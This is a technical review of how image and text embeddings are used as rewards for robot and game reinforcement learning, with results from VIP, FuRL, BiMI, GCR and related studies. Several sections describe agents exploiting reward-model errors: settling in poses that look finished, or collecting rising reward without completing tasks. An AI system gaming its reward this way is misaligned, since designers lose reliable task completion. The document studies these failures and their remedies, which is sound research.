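Let φ(o) be the embedding of image o, and let g be the goal image. The simplest reward is the negative distance −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses this reward with an encoder trained on the agent's own images. If the goal is a sentence, the designer needs a model such as CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. According to the survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), the usual reward is then the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

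The designer can also reward the change in either score from one step to the next. Suppose four successive images are at distances 5, 4, 4.5 and 2 from the goal. If the reward is the negative distance after each move, the three rewards are −4, −4.5 and −2. If it is the reduction in distance, they are 1, −0.5 and 2.5. Without discounting, the reductions add up to 3 for any route between the same two end points, while the sum of the negative distances also depends on the route and on how long the robot takes.

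Some methods use more than one goal image. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, compared each camera image with the frame at the same moment in a video of a person doing the task. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose comparing the end of an attempt with the final images of many successful demonstrations, using the vision encoder already in the robot's policy. They have not yet trained a robot this way, but they plan to give the reward only at the end because similarity to the final state usually doesn't rise steadily, even when the robot does the task correctly.

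### What training places close together

An embedding distance reflects what the encoder learned to treat as similar. CLIP's training loss raises the similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowers the image's similarity to the other captions in the batch. An image of a hand on the handle of a closed drawer and an image of a hand beside an open one may both match "opening a drawer" better than they match captions about dogs, but the loss doesn't require the image with the open drawer to score higher.

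Time-contrastive networks learn from video. For an anchor frame a, a positive frame p and a negative frame n, the training objective is

‖φ(a) − φ(p)‖² + α < ‖φ(a) − φ(n)‖²,

where α is a fixed margin. In the multi-view version, a and p show the same moment from two cameras, and n comes from another moment in the same video. The encoder has to ignore the camera angle and notice what changed, such as the amount of liquid in a cup. The single-view version has only one camera, so it treats frames up to 0.2 seconds apart as positives and more distant frames as negatives.

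Sermanet and colleagues tested both embeddings on a real robot that had to pour beads after seeing one human demonstration. The robot learned to pour consistently in 10 rounds of 10 attempts with the multi-view embedding, but failed with the single-view embedding, which had learned from the same recordings. In a separate test on videos of people pouring, the two embeddings had similar error rates for details such as the tilt of the container (21.4% for multi-view and 24.3% for single-view). They differed more at finding the matching stage of another video, which is closer to what the reward has to do. Their error rates there were 18.8% for multi-view and 25.8% for single-view, compared with 28.1% for random choice.

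Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained the R3M embedding on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. For any three frames in order, the time loss trains the embedding to place the first closer to the second than to the third. Two other loss terms encourage the embedding to capture what the video's description mentions and to stay compact. Nair and colleagues built and tested R3M as the input for policies that imitate demonstrations.

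The time loss doesn't ensure that the distance to the final frame falls at every step. Suppose an encoder places three successive frames on a line at 0, −1 and 1.1. The first frame is closer to the second (1) than to the third (1.1), as the loss requires. But the distance to the last frame rises from 1.1 to 2.1 after the first step, so a distance reward would penalize a correct move.

### VIP, an embedding designed to give rewards

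*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, a method that treats every clip of human video as a successful attempt to reach its last frame. If each step before the goal has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is γ, a frame K steps before the goal has the value −(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ). VIP trains the encoder so that the negative distance between the embeddings of the frame and the goal serves as this value.

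Videos do not record the actions in a form that a robot could learn from. Ma and colleagues therefore start from a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy must stay close to recorded behaviour, and convert it to its dual, an equivalent problem in which the unknown is a value function. If each action has only one possible outcome, the dual needs only pairs of consecutive frames. Write d(o) for the distance from frame o to the goal. Apart from a constant, their code minimises

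(1 − γ) × mean of d(o₀) + log of the mean of exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o)),

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames.

The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second grows when d(o) is less than 1 + γd(o′), so it pushes earlier frames away from the goal. Together they favour distances close to d(o) = 1 + γd(o′), as in a discounted count of the remaining steps. With the γ of 0.98 that Ma and colleagues used, a perfect fit would put a frame 10 steps before the goal at a distance of 9.1, and one 50 steps before it at 31.8. Ma and colleagues prove that if a distance represents the optimal values exactly, it falls at every step of an optimal path.

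They trained VIP on about 72,000 Ego4D clips with the same network architecture and settings as R3M, so most of the difference between the two comes from the objectives. (R3M also used text descriptions.)

Counting steps in human video has its own problems. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary distance is the same in both directions, but knocking over a cup takes a moment and refilling it takes much longer. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) add that if a person hesitates, every earlier frame appears further from the goal than it should. They also note that video collections contain mostly successes, so an encoder is trained on few attempts that look right but fail. This became a problem in their later robot experiments.

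### Which policy the VIP reward favours

Let S(o) be the negative distance −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖. The VIP reward for moving from o to o′ is

S(o′) − S(o) = (1 − γ)S(o′) + [γS(o′) − S(o)].

The bracketed term is potential shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. That policy therefore depends only on (1 − γ)S(o′), a reward for being near the goal image, as in *Robo-Dopamine*'s analysis. Ma and colleagues note that their reward preserves the optimal policy, but that policy is optimal for embedding distance, and the formula does not include the task reward.

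If the distance correctly reflects the number of steps the robot needs to reach the goal from every state, the best policy takes the fastest route to the goal, but an error in the distance can make a different policy score higher. Suppose a robot starts at distance 10 from a goal image that shows an open drawer with the gripper beside it. The robot can move its gripper to the position shown in 5 steps without touching the drawer, and the encoder wrongly assigns the resulting view a distance of 2. Opening the drawer takes 30 steps and brings the distance to 0. For simplicity, assume that the distance stays at 10 until either movement is complete and that the robot then stays still. With γ = 0.98, the discounted average distance is about 2.8 for moving only the gripper and 4.5 for opening the drawer, so the robot earns more reward by leaving the drawer closed.

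Without discounting, opening the drawer would earn more reward than the gesture, because it reduces the distance by 10 and the gesture reduces it by only 8. The same embedding can therefore favour different behaviour depending on how the learner adds up the reward.

### Tests in a simulated kitchen

In 2022, Ma and colleagues tested VIP in FrankaKitchen, where a simulated robot arm opens doors, turns knobs and moves other kitchen objects. They used 12 tasks, each seen from three cameras. In the easy setting, most attempts began with the gripper near the object and lasted 50 steps. In the hard setting, the gripper started above the edge of the stove and had 100 steps. The last frame of a demonstration served as the goal image. They compared VIP with R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on ImageNet photos, one with labels and one without (MoCo).

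The first experiment used a trajectory optimiser instead of a trained policy. At each step, the optimiser tried 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator and used the embedding reward to choose its next action. The rewards were changes in distance, which sum to the total change over a sequence, so each sequence's score depended only on the distance after the twelfth action. The optimiser therefore made no use of the dense reward's step-by-step detail.

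VIP succeeded in about 30% of the runs, and in 44% when the optimiser tried more sequences. R3M and the labelled ImageNet encoder, the strongest rivals, often did worse with more sequences. Trying more sequences finds behaviour that the reward rates more highly, so a falling success rate means that the highest-rated behaviour was often wrong. Designers with a simulator and a success test can run this check before training a policy.

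Further comparisons suggest that VIP's objective mattered more than the choice of video. MoCo and MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, still performed much worse than VIP when they were trained on Ego4D, as VIP was. A simpler method of learning values from the same videos outperformed the earlier encoders from easy starting points, but was much less effective than VIP from hard ones.

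Ma and colleagues then trained policies online, using each encoder for both the reward and the policy's visual input. VIP reached about 40% success overall. When they kept VIP's visual input but used the sparse task reward, the policy solved nothing. A sparse reward also failed when the policy received the simulator's exact state. This learner, which trained for 500,000 steps from easy starts and a million from hard ones, therefore needed the dense reward. The 40% may overstate final performance because each policy kept its best score from the tests during training, even if it later got worse.

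The VIP paper also compared the embedding rewards with the simulator's hand-written dense rewards, on trajectories the optimiser produced. For 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward correlated strongly with the hand-written one in at least one of three camera views, with R² as high as 0.95. Some other views had regions where the two rewards disagreed. The hand-written reward also includes terms for the robot's pose and its approach to the object, so an embedding that followed the arm and missed the object could still correlate with it.

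### Four tasks on a real robot

The real-robot experiments used the reward in a safer way. Ma and colleagues collected 20 demonstrations for each of three tasks, and 10 demonstrations plus 20 failures for a fourth, closing a drawer. They trained policies to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each action by exp(τR) rather than equally, as plain imitation does. R is the action's embedding reward, and τ sets how strongly the reward affects the weight. With τ = 0.1, an action whose reward is 10 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight.

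The table gives success rates over 10 attempts per task.

| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place melon | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Using VIP's reward beat plain imitation in every task, by an average of 52.5 percentage points. R3M's reward helped on the two pushing tasks but not on the two harder ones. A version of VIP trained only on the demonstrations for each task failed completely, so VIP needed the broad video training.

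In these experiments, the policies could not try new behaviour to get more embedding reward. The rewards were only needed to pick out the useful steps in recordings that were mostly successful. A reward can work well for that and still have errors that a robot would find by trial and error, so these results are weaker evidence for VIP as a reward for online training.

### Smooth distance curves as a predictor

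Ma and colleagues attribute VIP's success to smoothness. For each encoder, they plotted the distance from each video frame to the last one and counted the "bumps", the steps on which that distance rises. On their robot demonstrations, bumps made up an average of 24% of steps for VIP, 32% for R3M, 37% for the labelled ImageNet encoder, 38% for MoCo and 44% for CLIP. VIP also had more small positive rewards than R3M and far fewer extreme rewards, positive or negative. A designer can compute these figures from a few videos without training anything.

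The explanation is plausible, since a learner that seeks higher reward can get stuck at a local maximum. But the curves come almost entirely from successful demonstrations, so they mainly show how the reward changes when the robot does the task correctly. An embedding that recorded only the gripper's position could give a smooth curve for a demonstration of opening a drawer. It would give the same curve for a robot that missed the handle and pulled back anyway. To detect this, the designer would have to compare the rewards for successful attempts with those for similar-looking failures.

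Some bumps are also correct, because an expert can make unnecessary movements. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert policy that moves away from an object before returning to close it. A reward learned from the order of frames in this demonstration would teach the robot the same detour, but it would have fewer bumps on the expert's video than a reward that scored the detour as unnecessary.

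### Whether a good encoder gives a good reward

Ma and colleagues tested whether VIP's results could be explained by its being a better image encoder. They trained imitation policies on each encoder's embeddings, without any reward. The average success rate was 55.9% with R3M, 53.6% with VIP, 45.0% with MoCo and 44.3% with CLIP. R3M was therefore slightly better than VIP as an encoder, although it was much worse as a reward.

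*For Pre-Trained Vision Models in Motor Control, Not All Policy Learning Methods* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the difference on a larger scale. It tested 14 pretrained vision models on 21 simulated tasks with three ways of learning a policy: reinforcement learning with the simulator's own reward, plain imitation, and reinforcement learning with a reward computed from embeddings. To compute the embedding reward, an algorithm matched the frames of an attempt to those of one demonstration so that the total distance between matched frames was as small as possible. The distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity of the frames' embeddings, and each frame's reward was the negative of the total distance to its matches.

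R3M ranked first in plain imitation but second to last with the embedding reward, where its success rate was 25% (averaged over the middle half of the results). MAE scored close to zero with this reward in all three environments. The best models with this reward, including MoCo v2 and DINO, had learned to give similar embeddings to different views of the same image.

An imitation policy can learn to reweight the coordinates of an embedding, but a distance uses them as they are. Suppose that opening a drawer moves one coordinate from 0 to 0.1, and that changes in lighting move another by up to 1. The policy network can learn to amplify the first coordinate and ignore the second, but a passing shadow may change a reward based on distance ten times as much as opening the drawer does.

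Hu and colleagues found that policy success had different predictors in plain imitation and with the embedding reward. For plain imitation in FrankaKitchen, they trained a linear layer to predict object positions, joint angles and other details from the embedding. Its error had a correlation of −0.78 with the policy's success. For the embedding reward, the best predictor was how accurately a model classified ImageNet photos by finding the most similar labelled photos in its embedding space, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the policy's success. That makes sense, because the reward and this classification method both depend on whether nearby embeddings have similar content. However, the correlation covers only the models trained on ImageNet, and MAE, which had very low accuracy and policy success, may account for much of it.

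These results also count against smoothness as a general predictor. R3M had fewer bumps than MoCo in Ma and colleagues' demonstrations, but MoCo v2 gave a much better reward than R3M in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differed, and Ma and colleagues' reward measured distance to a goal image while Hu and colleagues' matched a whole demonstration. Hu and colleagues also combined the embedding reward with imitation to stabilise training, so their success rates don't measure the reward alone. Still, they found that the simulator's reward correlated strongly with the embedding reward from MoCo v2, less with R3M's and hardly at all with MAE's.

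With the simulator's reward, the results varied too much to rank the encoders. Repeating the reinforcement learning experiment with six new random seeds changed R3M's success rate by about 25 percentage points. Hu and colleagues estimated that a reliable comparison of R3M with one other model would take at least 40 runs of each. Many experiments on learned rewards use three to ten runs.

### Predicting a dense reward from frozen embeddings

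An embedding may still contain the information needed for a good reward when distances in it make a poor one. Krack and colleagues tested whether a small trained network could extract that information. They froze a text encoder and DINOv3, a recent vision model. The small network received embeddings of two camera views and of the instruction, and learned to rank pairs of images as the simulator's dense reward ranked them. It used a grid of vectors for different parts of each image, which preserves where things are, instead of one vector per image. The training data covered 24 simulated tasks and included expert and random behaviour.

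On new trajectories, the model ranked over 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, probably because an object slipping out of the gripper changes the reward sharply but the image very little. Within single trajectories, the predicted order was much closer to the true order for expert behaviour than for random behaviour, where the differences in reward are smaller. A robot that learns from scratch starts with behaviour closer to random.

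The model had learned to score opening a drawer, and Krack and colleagues also tested it on closing one. Pairwise accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, which is about chance. But the simulator's reward for closing a drawer is almost binary and the model's predictions are dense, so the two disagree on many pairs even where the predictions may be useful. On expert trajectories, the rank correlation fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

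Krack and colleagues then trained policies with PPO on eight of the tasks the model had already seen. They kept a binary success reward and added the model's score as a potential. Policies could solve most of the tasks with either this reward or the simulator's dense reward, but not with the success reward alone. No policy solved the assembly task with any of the three rewards. Offline accuracy therefore coincided with training success, but the experiment did not vary the model's accuracy, so it can't show how much was needed.

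They caution that the shaping guarantee doesn't strictly apply, because an image may not show the whole state. This seems too pessimistic for a simulator with fixed cameras, where the state determines the image. A score computed from the image is then a function of the state, and the usual proof works if the potential is 0 at the end of the episode.

Distances can also work well alongside a success signal. In *SRPO*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Each successful attempt received a reward of 1. Each failed attempt received a single score between 0 and 1, with a higher score if its video embedding was closer to those of the policy's recent successes. An error in the embedding could put two failures in the wrong order but could not rank a failure above a success. The success rate rose from 48.9% to 99.2% in 200 training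 steps. Another method, SimpleVLA-RL, reached 96.9% with only success or failure as its reward, so most of that improvement may have been possible without the embedding.

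## How embedding rewards fail during training

Unlike *SRPO*, most methods give the agent an embedding reward on every step, so the agent can find and repeat whatever behaviour the embedding scores too highly. It may settle in a state that looks finished and never reach success. It may also learn to collect steady reward for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction.

### Stuck short of the door handle

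*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained SAC on ten tasks from Meta-world, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. On every step, the agent received the task reward (1 for success and 0 otherwise) plus 0.05 times the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the current camera image and a sentence describing the task. The embeddings came from LIV, a vision-language model designed for robotics. The policy received the simulator's exact state, so the images affected only the reward.

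On the door-opening task, the arm moved to where the gripper would end up after opening the door, without touching the handle. Once the arm settles there, the agent never succeeds, so it never receives the task reward that would correct the similarity score. According to the paper's text, this agent was trained on similarity alone, but according to the caption, it also received the task reward. Agents trained either way had a final success rate of 0 on this task.

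The similarity is also a plain reward at each step, not the discounted change in a potential, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. If the false end position scores 0.2 higher than the approach to the handle, the agent earns 0.01 less per step by leaving it. Staying there for 100 steps is worth as much as one success.

The table gives success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs.

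| Task | Task reward only | Similarity only | Both | Both, with relay | Both, with relay and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button from above | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Open door | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Close drawer | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Push object | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Reach target | 60% | 0% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
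| Close window | 60% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Open window | 80% | 0% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Insert peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 37% | 0% | 28% | 54% | 76% |

Adding the similarity score lowered the average success rate from 37% to 28%. It helped only with reaching, where success depends only on the arm's position. With five runs per task, a single run can change a task's success rate by 20 percentage points, so the average is more informative than most of the individual task results.

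Fu and colleagues propose two remedies, relay and alignment. In relay, a second SAC agent trains on the task reward alone and takes turns with the first at controlling the arm. The second agent gets no reward for staying in the trap, so it may move the arm out, and both agents learn from the shared experience. Relay stops once the agents have collected 2,500 samples from successful attempts.

Alignment trains two small networks on top of the frozen vision-language model to score images from successful attempts above images from failures, and later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success, the networks learn to rank failures by embedding distance from a goal image. Even without the goal image, the average was 70%.

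Alignment learns from the agent's successes, so it depends on relay to help the agent succeed first. Without relay, the method failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door. The gains were smaller when the goal position changed between episodes. The average success rate was 49.8% with the task reward alone, 57.4% with similarity and relay added, and 64.6% with alignment as well. No version learned to insert a peg or to pick up and place an object, both of which require grasping an object and then moving it carefully.

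### Reward for behaviour that doesn't follow the instruction

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity rewards on longer tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game, the agent had a list of 97 instructions. In Minigrid, it had to visit objects in a set order across a grid of rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, the instructions led towards mining a diamond.

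The experiments used two reward models, both based on CLIP and fine-tuned on expert play. Pixl2R compares the instruction with the latest frame, and ELLM- compares it with changes over several frames. Each instruction stays active until the agent has accumulated a reward of 2 for it. If wrong behaviour has a similarity of 0.5 at each step, the agent reaches that total in four steps, and the model starts rewarding the next instruction even though the agent hasn't carried out the current one.

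The comparison was with DEIR, which gives a bonus for novel observations and does not use the instructions. All agents trained with PPO. The score combines success rates on all subtasks, so agents that can do many of them reliably score higher.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (novelty bonus) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
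| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three environments, agents did worse with either similarity reward alone than with no added reward, although the differences in Montezuma's Revenge were tiny. In Minigrid, adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. In Crafter, some of the harm came from the instructions, a fixed list with no guidance on what to do when zombies attack. Huang and colleagues report that following them hindered the agent. Minigrid is therefore the clearest case of harm from the reward model.

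Huang and colleagues trace the errors to two properties of cosine similarity. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that the score depends more on shared words or appearance than on what has changed in the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" are nearly the same sentence but lead to different states. The second is composition insensitivity. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may get a high score for only picking up the tool, or for doing both in the wrong order.

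To test for these properties, they took trajectories paired with matching instructions and changed one or the other. They reversed the frames, added "do not" to the instruction, joined two pairs and swapped the order of either the trajectories or the instructions, or removed half of the trajectory. The reward models still gave the altered pairs high scores.

Some of these alterations matter more than others for training. An agent never receives a negated instruction in these games, so that error does no direct harm. In another alteration, the trajectory completes two tasks but the instruction asks for only the first, so a high score is arguably correct. The tests with missing or misordered steps are closer to what an agent does while learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards over large areas of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

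### False positives compared with false negatives

A reward model can also miss correct behaviour. To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced the learned model with rewards computed from the game's internal state. One version gave no reward at some percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. Agents did worse with these false positives than with the missing rewards.

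The same error rate can produce different numbers of errors. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals, a 10% error rate adds 100 false rewards if the errors are false positives, but removes only one true reward if they are false negatives.

Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the goal was to leave through a particular door. The novelty bonus was RND (random network distillation), which predates DEIR. The last column measures the total reward the agent collected during training, so it is higher for agents that learn sooner.

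| Reward added to PPO | Success rate | Area under the learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | All runs failed |
| Correct rewards for instructions | 100% | 0.287 |
| Novelty bonus | 100% | 0.550 |
| Novelty bonus and correct rewards | 100% | 0.608 |
| Novelty bonus and correct rewards, plus small rewards near subgoals | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Novelty bonus and rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% | 0.051 |

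When the agent could earn rewards in any order, it kept walking left to the door to try to collect the reward for the last instruction, although it had no key. Rewards near subgoals had a milder effect, but they still drew agents over cliffs close to the correct route.

Huang and colleagues treat training with only the novelty bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, in which the agent misses every reward for following instructions. By this comparison, false positives do far more harm than false negatives. But the comparison depends on the novelty bonus, which is enough to solve the task. Without the bonus, removing all the instruction rewards lowers the success rate from 100% to 0%. Missing rewards therefore do little harm only if the agent has another way to find the goal.

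Even the correct rewards led to slower learning than the novelty bonus. The instructions sent the agent along a ladder and a conveyor belt, while the agent with the novelty bonus discovered it could jump straight to a rope.

### What the theory proves

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that false positives are worse than false negatives. They use Cheng and colleagues' split of a policy's shortfall into regret and bias, and treat the similarity reward as the heuristic h that estimates V\*. After a false positive, the agent still has to go back and complete the instruction, so it is further from the goal than the score implies, and h overestimates V\*.

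The upper bound on the bias counts the heuristic's underestimates only along the best policy's path, but counts its overestimates in every state the learner visits. If the heuristic meets the pessimism condition, the overestimate term cannot be positive. A single overrated state is enough to break the condition, even if the heuristic overrates none of the states that follow it. The overestimate term can then grow as the learner visits more overrated states.

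A looser upper bound allows a worse result but does not prove slower learning, since an agent with the looser bound may still do better. The argument also leaves out regret, which measures how well the learner has solved the reshaped task so far.

False negatives can also raise the bound in this analysis, and they can even break the pessimism condition. Suppose the heuristic gives state 2 of the five-state corridor a score of 0.2 and all the other states their correct values. State 1 then has a score of 0.81, so the condition requires the best move from it to be worth at least 0.81. That move leads to state 0 and is worth only 0.9 × 0.73, or about 0.66. Huang and colleagues had already replaced an earlier proof after a reviewer found problems with it, and the experiments remain the better evidence for their claim.

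### A remedy that makes the reward less dense

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), replaces the continuous score with an occasional reward. They choose a similarity threshold that about 90% of a set of correct trajectory-instruction pairs pass. The agent gets a single reward, only when it passes the threshold, and the next instruction then becomes active. BiMI reduces this reward by the share of steps on which the previous policy passed the threshold. If that policy appeared to fulfil an instruction on 40% of its steps, the reward would be 0.6 instead of 1.

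The threshold is set using only correct pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that few wrong pairs will pass. The main protection against false rewards is that the agent can't collect the same one repeatedly. Each table cell lists the score with Pixl2R first, then with ELLM-.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous similarity | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
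| Single reward above the threshold | 0.137 / 0.151 | 31.2 / 29.7 | 10.7 / 11.1 |
| BiMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

In Minigrid, a less dense reward from the same model led to a much better policy. In Crafter, reducing the size of frequent rewards hurt performance, because an agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive.

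The gains look smaller when compared with DEIR, the novelty bonus, alone. BiMI and DEIR together clearly beat DEIR only in Montezuma's Revenge, where DEIR scored 0.174. The two performed about the same in Minigrid, and in Crafter the combination did worse than PPO with no added reward.

Accuracy on recorded data would not have warned a designer about these failures. With the threshold, the Crafter version of ELLM- had a reported precision of 0.98 on test data, which means that only 2% of the pairs it accepted were wrong. (This figure may be too high. The recall was 0.97, and the reported F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.85. Those two numbers imply a precision of about 0.76.)

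Precision, the share of accepted attempts that are correct, also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a model accepts 97% of correct attempts and 1% of wrong ones. In a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99%. If an untrained agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the model's precision drops to about 9%.

### Rising reward without success

An agent can also learn to seek out false positives. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give an example in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* from Assemble-Nut, a Meta-world task in which the robot must pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, rather than from an embedding distance. The model receives frames from the attempt and a written prompt, and outputs 1 for complete or 0 for incomplete.

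The agent trained only on the outputs of a model queried at every step. Over five runs, the agent collected more reward as training went on but never completed the task.

The errors were already visible in the demonstrations. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three expert demonstrations into clips that ended at different steps. With the original prompt, the model marked 5.3% of the unfinished clips as successes, but only 0.6% of the finished ones. It was almost nine times as likely to reward an unfinished clip as a finished one, so an agent trained on these answers could expect to lose reward by completing the task.

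One way to reduce false positives is to have a second model rewrite the prompt repeatedly and keep the version that does best on the demonstrations, with scoring that gives far more weight to avoiding false positives than to recognising successes. For Assemble-Nut, the chosen prompt produced no false positives and recognised 14.9% of the finished clips. In the main experiments, which gave a reward only at the end of each episode, policies generally did better with the rewritten prompts than with the originals.

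However, avoiding false positives is not enough. On a task of pulling a box with a stick, the original prompt produced no false positives but also failed to recognise any successes.

The same experiments included RoboCLIP, which uses embeddings to compare a video of the attempt with a video of a demonstration. Its raw scores for successful demonstrations of the same task differed by up to a factor of 1,000. Even after Gumbsch and colleagues rescaled the scores, agents trained on them solved none of the four Meta-world tasks.

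### Where similarity rewards worked

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents entirely on rewards from CLIP and found no reward hacking. Their agents found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, and opened apps on a simulated Android phone. The true reward on goals the agents had not trained on rose along with the CLIP reward during training. A steady gap remained between the two, but the true reward didn't fall within the training budget. A longer run might still have shown the kind of decline that Gao and colleagues measured in language models.

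The thresholded CLIP reward differs from the continuous similarity that failed in Minigrid. CLIP compares the image with the current goal and with other possible goals, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, which can amplify small differences. For example, if the image has a similarity of 0.30 with the current goal and 0.29 with the only alternative, a softmax temperature of 0.01 gives the current goal a probability of 73%. The agent receives a reward of 1 if this probability passes a threshold, and the episode then ends, so a false positive can be rewarded only once per episode.

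In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid with a dense reward and no task reward. The dense reward was the cosine similarity between the humanoid's image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". Human ratings gave a success rate of 100% on five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. The rate was 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and for standing on one leg.

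For each pose, the researchers evaluated the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. If the agents had been exploiting CLIP's errors, this choice would have favoured the policies that exploited them most, so the five perfect scores are good evidence against reward hacking on those poses. One of the researchers rated the policies after viewing 100 attempts per pose.

Model size mattered a great deal. The humanoid learned to kneel with the largest public CLIP model but had a success rate of 0 with three smaller ones. The EPIC distance between the CLIP reward and human labels fell smoothly as model size increased, so it ranked the models sensibly but didn't show how large a model had to be for training to succeed. Baumli and colleagues tested models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters and also found that larger ones made more accurate judgements and trained better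 agents.

These results fit with the failures on Meta-world, where Fu and colleagues tried the method of Rocamonde and colleagues and solved none of the ten tasks. A humanoid that looks as if it is kneeling has completed its task, but a door may still be closed when the gripper is in the right place. The humanoid's failures also involve success that is hard to see, because crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish these poses.

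### Which conditions matter

A true success signal helps, but it doesn't guarantee learning and isn't always needed. The agents in *FuRL* had one and still got stuck because they never succeeded, so they never triggered it. DEG, the method in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*, learned many Meta-world tasks without one.

DEG fine-tunes a video generator on three to five expert videos. At the start of each episode, the generator makes a guide video that begins with the robot's current view. One part of the reward is the increase in similarity to the guide's next target frame. The other part adds i points when the agent closely matches frame i, but only if it has not already matched that frame or a later one.

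This means an agent earns less reward if it skips the middle of the task, where the robot handles the object. With an 80-frame guide and before discounting, an agent that goes straight to the final pose earns 80 from the second part, while one that closely matches every frame in order earns 3,240. DEG outperformed the other learned rewards in the comparison on 10 of 12 tasks. With a success signal added, DEG matched the benchmark's hand-written dense reward on most of 16 tasks.

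*On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards* (Biza, Weng et al., 2024) gives more direct evidence that a reward model needs to learn from failures. It reports that VIP gave a high value to an image in which the arm was in its goal pose but had not picked up the cube. According to the paper, agents tend to discover such errors because the false goal is easier to reach than the real one.

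GCR adds a loss term that lowers the similarity between goal images and the last frames of recent failed episodes. If the agent finds a state that wrongly scores high, this term trains the reward model to score it lower. At each step, the agent receives the success reward plus the change in similarity.

Biza and colleagues compared GCR with VIP on four simulated tasks, giving the agent the success reward in both cases. With VIP, the agent learned only to lift a cube, even when VIP continued training on the agent's new experience. With GCR, the agent learned that task, a harder version of it and moving a can in all four runs, and learned to stack blocks in one of four. So training the reward model on new data was not enough, and it also had to learn which episodes had failed. The failures probably have to come from the agent itself. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with altered expert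 trajectories as negative examples, but their agents still received many false positives.

GCR helped less when the agent had enough demonstrations with recorded actions. With one demonstration of lifting a cube, GCR raised the average return from 28 to 307. With five, it raised the return from 272 to 287. On three real-robot tasks, agents learned in one to two hours with GCR and failed with the success reward alone. Other vision models produced the success signal in those tasks, so it was not perfectly reliable either.

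Longer tasks give a reward model more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly passes each instruction 5% of the time, independently, an agent has about a 60% chance of completing 10 instructions without a false pass, and less than a 1% chance of completing 97. The experiments fit this pattern, since static poses worked well and long sequences of instructions did not. But the tasks also differ in their images, algorithms and reward models, and none of these experiments varied only the length of a task.

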